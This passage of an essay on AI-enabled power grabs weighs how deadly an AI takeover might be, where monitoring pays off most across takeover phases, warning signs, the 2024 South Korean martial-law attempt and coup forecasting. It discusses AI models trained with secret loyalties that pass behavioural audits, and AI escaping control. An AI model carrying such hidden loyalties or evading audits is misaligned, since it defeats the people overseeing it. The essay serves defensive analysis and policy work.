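Greenblatt finds human coups somewhat reassuring, because they are often bloodless and plotters often do best by keeping them that way. His critics answer that human plotters want subjects and fear foreign sanctions, while an AI might need neither subjects nor trade. Greenblatt replies that rulers of mineral-rich countries also need few of their citizens. The record of coups suggests that killing is often a poor way to take power. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do after taking power, because even Stalin and Mao needed workers and soldiers, and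 an AI might not.

The closest historical parallel to deaths from industrial growth may be the Great Leap famine, whose victims were no threat to the government. But China's leaders eventually changed course, while an AI that did not need people might have no reason to.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses broader comparisons, including past inventions and the effect of newly dominant species on others. Depending on the comparison, the estimated chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the estimated share of humanity's resources that AI would control ranges from 5% to 60%. These estimates suggest that AI is more likely to gain great power than to kill everyone, but the comparisons are loose and the results depend largely on which one is used.

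There are no past AI takeovers to count, so even one person's estimates can change a great deal. Greenblatt put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50% before writing his notes, then lowered it to about 20%. Christiano advises treating his percentages as having half a significant figure.

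## Where to put monitoring effort

Monitoring helps only if someone notices a takeover while others can still stop it and there is still harm to prevent. The phase with the most deaths is therefore not necessarily the best one to watch. For example, noticing the killing would not save anyone if a ruler or an AI system began killing only after nobody could stop it.

### What makes a phase worth watching

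The value of monitoring a phase is roughly the chance of noticing the takeover during it, times the chance of stopping it at that point, times the harm that stopping it would avoid. This table uses invented figures for a takeover that would eventually cause 100 units of harm.

| Phase | Chance of noticing | Chance of stopping it | Harm still avoidable | Value of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0.2 | 0.9 | 100 | 18 |
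| Consolidation | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70 | 16.8 |
| Secure control | 0.95 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.95 |

Monitoring is most valuable during preparation, by a small margin, although nobody has been hurt yet. A takeover is much easier to notice during consolidation, but by then it is harder to stop and 30 units of harm have already happened. Monitoring has very little value once control is secure, even though half of the harm is still to come.

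The first two phases are too close to rank confidently. Consolidation would rank higher if the chance of stopping the new rulers were 33% instead of 30%. But a fast AI-enabled takeover might cut that chance to 5%, because the new rulers would depend on few people who could still refuse to cooperate. The value of watching consolidation would then fall from 16.8 to 2.8.

Where extra effort would do most good depends on how much value it adds in each phase, not on these totals. Raising the chance of noticing a plot by 10 percentage points adds 9 units of value in preparation but only 2.1 in consolidation, because a plot noticed early is much easier to stop. Extra monitoring should therefore go to preparation unless those 10 points take more than about four times as much effort there. They might, since plotters hide their preparations. In the fast takeover, the same improvement during consolidation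 adds only 0.35 units, so preparation is the better choice unless it takes more than about 26 times as much effort.

AI could also make preparation harder to detect. If secret loyalties cut the chance of noticing a plot from 20% to 3%, monitoring preparation would be worth only 2.7 units, about the same as monitoring consolidation in the fast takeover. Existing monitoring would then do little good in any phase, but better ways of detecting secret loyalties would be as valuable as before.

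Watching more than one phase may still be worthwhile, because a plot missed early may be caught later. With the original figures, watching both preparation and consolidation would avoid about 32 units of harm, if plots missed early are no harder to catch later.

Real coups give only a rough idea of these chances. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. About 46% of the attempts that went ahead failed, but many failed during the seizure, before any consolidation. We can't use the number of conspiracies to estimate how often someone catches a plot, because nobody knows how many plots dissolved unnoticed.

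### Signs in each phase

A sign is useful only if someone can see it and has somebody to tell who is able to act.

| Phase | Sign | Who could see it | Whom they could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Only a few people can use a company's strongest models | Employees and security staff | The board, legislators from several parties |
| Preparation | A model shows traces of a secret loyalty | Auditors who can inspect the model and its training | AI safety institutes, legislators, the model's buyers |
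| Preparation | Large amounts of computing power go to work that nobody can explain | Data-centre staff, cloud providers | Auditors, regulators |
| Consolidation | Rulers replace judges, inspectors or auditors | Officials, lawyers, journalists | Legislators, the public |
| Consolidation | Rulers claim or extend emergency powers | Legislators, lawyers | Courts, the public |
| Consolidation | New armed units answer to one person, or commanders lose their posts | Officers, foreign diplomats | Legislators, allied governments |
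| Secure control | Courts, elections and the press can no longer change policy | Almost everyone | Foreign governments, exiles |

While plotters prepare a power grab, most of the people who could notice work for the organisation that the plotters control or hope to use. Forethought therefore recommends secure reporting channels and legal protection for whistleblowers. It also wants AI systems that are asked to help with a coup to alert independent people.

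An audit for secret loyalties has to go beyond testing how a model behaves, because someone may have trained the model to pass the tests. Forethought argues that auditors need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and the record of every change to it. A company can also take a digital fingerprint of a model immediately after training, store it in several places and check later that the model still matches it. This would expose any tampering since then, but not a loyalty that someone had built in during training.

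Heavy use of computing power is a useful warning sign because building the most sophisticated secret loyalties into an AI model may require a lot of it. A company could require several people to approve any large project and then compare its records of computer use with each person's duties. But legitimate work can look the same. Researchers improving audits may need to build models with secret loyalties to practise on, and a programmer has to find a security flaw before fixing it. Some misuse is visible only across many sessions, so someone has to review the records afterwards as well as block suspicious requests.

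Signs of consolidation are easier to see, but each can have an innocent explanation. In Sahoo and Shenk's model, some pairs of emergency powers were dangerous even though no single power was, so somebody needs to look at all of them together. Purges may also come too late to serve as a warning. If Sudduth is right that rulers purge when elites are temporarily weak, the people best placed to resist have already lost much of their ability to do so by the time the dismissals begin.

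Once a ruler has secured control, the signs are obvious, but hardly anyone in the country can act on them. Foreign governments can still offer refuge or impose sanctions, so monitoring may save some victims even if it cannot remove the ruler.

### South Korea in December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent special forces to parliament and the election commission. Very few people had expected this attempted self-coup, which collapsed within hours.

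Investigators found that preparations had begun in October 2023 or earlier, according to Asia News Network's *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law*. A military commander later testified that the defence minister and the intelligence chief had objected when Yoon spoke of martial law at a dinner in March 2024. Neither warned the public. Yoon later moved the defence minister to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, who helped plan the declaration.

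Opposition politicians could see little more than the appointments, and the people who had stronger evidence worked for the government. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that from July 2024 the opposition asked whether Yoon's choices for defence minister and key military commands were a prelude to martial law. Yoon had given important security posts to former pupils of his high school. In August, the opposition lawmaker Kim Min-seok warned that a declaration was coming, but most people dismissed this as partisan talk, according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. The leader of the ruling party, Han Dong-hoon, mocked the opposition's claims and asked for "a shred of evidence", according to The Korea Times (2024).

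Yoon announced martial law at 22:27. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of parliament demanded this, so the outcome depended on whether lawmakers could meet. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to parliament and asked citizens to come and defend it. Civilians held soldiers back from the main chamber. The troops had also been slow to arrive, and some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled. Shortly after 01:00, all 190 lawmakers present, out of 300, voted to end martial law, including some from Yoon's party. Yoon lifted it at about 04:30.

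The lawmakers needed more than two and a half hours to gather and vote. An automated force that simply obeyed orders might have sealed the building in minutes. GIGA thinks a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded even with human soldiers.

Yoon was still president the next morning. A first attempt to impeach him failed on 7 December because most of his party boycotted the vote, but parliament impeached him a week later. His security guards blocked investigators from arresting him until 15 January 2025, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April.

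In February 2026, a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. In July, the Supreme Court finalized a seven-year sentence against him on charges that included obstructing his arrest. His appeal of the life sentence was still pending in late November, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026). Prosecutors also charged ministers and other officials. The former interior minister received seven years for passing on orders to cut off power and water to critical media, as JURIST's *South Korea court sentences former minister to prison* reports.

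In another case, Yoon was accused of sending drones over North Korea's capital around October 2024 to provoke a reaction and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026, an appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The flights would have looked like an ordinary, if reckless, military operation to anyone who did not know their purpose. These punishments may deter future presidents, but the courts could impose them only because the attempt had failed.

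### How well can anyone forecast coups and mass killing?

Kim Min-seok was right in August that Yoon would declare martial law. Two days after the declaration, he said he was "100 percent certain" that Yoon would try again (The Korea Times, *Lawmaker says he's '100 percent certain' of second martial law declaration*, 2024), but there was no second declaration. False alarms are a larger problem for statistical forecasts, because coups and mass killings are so rare that even a good model produces many of them.

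Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* describes a model that forecasts coups from information about leaders, elections, ethnic politics and living conditions. Its developers tested it on the years 2010 to 2019, when only 1.2% of country-years had a coup attempt. The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* reports a similar test of forecasts of new mass killings since 1994. Both models did well at ranking countries by risk in these tests.

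| Forecast | Ranking score | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coup attempts | 0.81 | About 5%, averaged over different thresholds |
| New mass killings | 0.85 | About 5%, if a risk of 4% or more counts as an alarm |

Coup alarms for countries chosen at random would have been correct about 1% of the time. The model's alarms were correct roughly four times as often, but about 20 were still false for each correct one.

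In 21 of the 33 new mass killings, the mass-killing model had ranked the country among the 30 at highest risk. An alarm set at 4% risk would have caught 71% of the 33, again with about 20 false alarms for each one. This count is strict, because a forecast made a year too early can count as wrong. The model is better at showing where mass killing might happen than when. Its strongest predictors include a large population, high infant mortality and earlier mass killings, none of which changes quickly, and a country's estimated risk often stays high for about five years. The model is therefore a poor guide to which phase of a takeover is most dangerous.

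Other forecasts have had some success. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) describes a model developed at the International Monetary Fund that gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023. A model can do this and still raise many false alarms. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa*, a group of 69 forecasters put the chance of a successful coup within six months at 28%, and soldiers then seized power in Madagascar in October 2025. That outcome is consistent with the forecast, since events with a 28% chance should happen more than a quarter of the time.

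How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. Suppose that 5% of alarms are correct, that each correct alarm warns of 100 units of harm, and that responding would prevent half of that harm on average. Each response then prevents an average of 2.5 units. A request for records or an extra audit would probably do less harm than that. Arresting a general or closing an AI company could do far more, so alarms this unreliable can justify a closer look but not drastic action.

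Models like these would probably have rated South Korea, a rich democracy, at low risk of a coup. They are even less suited to predicting AI-enabled coups, because there are no past cases to learn from. Signs inside an AI company would be much more direct evidence of coup risk than infant mortality is, but nobody yet knows how often they would raise false alarms.

### Could monitoring make things worse?

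A plotter who expects to be caught may act sooner, which is another form of the commitment problem. South Korea's martial law declaration is a possible example. The Korea Times' *Former defense minister warned of leaks before martial law declaration, reports say* (2024) describes how Kim Yong-hyun told people that information seemed to be leaking, and suggests that this may have brought the declaration forward.

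Haste can also ruin a plot. Yoon's troops arrived late, which gave lawmakers time to meet. A plotter whose AI systems were already in place might lose much less by hurrying. That is a reason to start monitoring before anyone has such systems, and to audit every developer routinely so that being audited does not suggest suspicion. A safe way out, such as a guarantee that outsiders would enforce, could also make a desperate attempt less attractive. Monitoring may prevent other plots from starting. Forethought argues that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

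The monitors may also join the plot. Yoon's plan relied on South Korea's military counterintelligence command to arrest opponents, and the command's head, Yeo In-hyung, received a prison sentence in the drone case. Yoon had reversed earlier reforms of the security services. A monitoring agency is unlikely to stop a president if its leaders depend on that president for their jobs.

One remedy is to have several monitors with different employers, so that a plotter would have to win over all of them. This is harder with AI, because the auditors may themselves rely on AI systems. If one developer is far ahead, its systems may be the only ones able to find a sophisticated secret loyalty, and they may have the same loyalty. Forethought cites this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into a single project.

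Hadshar raised a different objection in her interview with Qureshi. Audits for secret loyalties may change who is most likely to seize power without making a seizure much less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that company executives have a 6% chance of taking power and a head of state has a 4% chance. Audits cut the executives' chance to 2%, but trustworthy systems that openly obey the head of state raise that leader's chance to 7%. The total falls only from 10% to 9%.

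This is a good argument against relying on audits alone. It is weaker if the same rules also limit the head of state, for example by requiring several officials to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. Hadshar prefers measures that would help against many kinds of power grab. She suggests giving legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI, and making AI companies' capabilities and their deals with governments more transparent. But she warns that people may struggle to distinguish ordinary corruption from a permanent shift of power, and that wars or unemployment may distract them.

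### Proposed safeguards and actual rules

Forethought proposes different rules for different AI capabilities. Releasing every capability to the public would be the simplest way to prevent exclusive access, but it would also help terrorists and hostile states.

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Planning and strategy | The public where possible, otherwise many independent groups, including all political parties |
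| Hacking | First the people who protect critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees from several teams and outside auditors |
| Weapons design | A restricted group, overseen by several government bodies |

It also recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, that no one person control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and that each weapon have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment. It admits that its rules could slow useful work and that a powerful leader might remove many of them. Some would be harder to remove, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company, which a government cannot change by itself.

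Companies and governments have adopted parts of this programme. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model follows the proposed order for hacking abilities. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Its definition of such risks covers weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed by AI without human oversight, and AI that escapes its developer's control. The definition does not specifically mention an executive who uses obedient AI to take power, so an employee who discovered a secret loyalty could not be sure of protection.

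The European Union's AI Act sets safety requirements for the most capable general-purpose models, but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Forethought is most concerned about loyal AI in those settings. Neither law specifically requires anyone to look for secret loyalties or limits how many autonomous weapons one person may command.

Such limits may be easier to agree on early. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support them while nobody knows who will be able to seize power. A president who already commanded an obedient automated army would have much less reason to agree.
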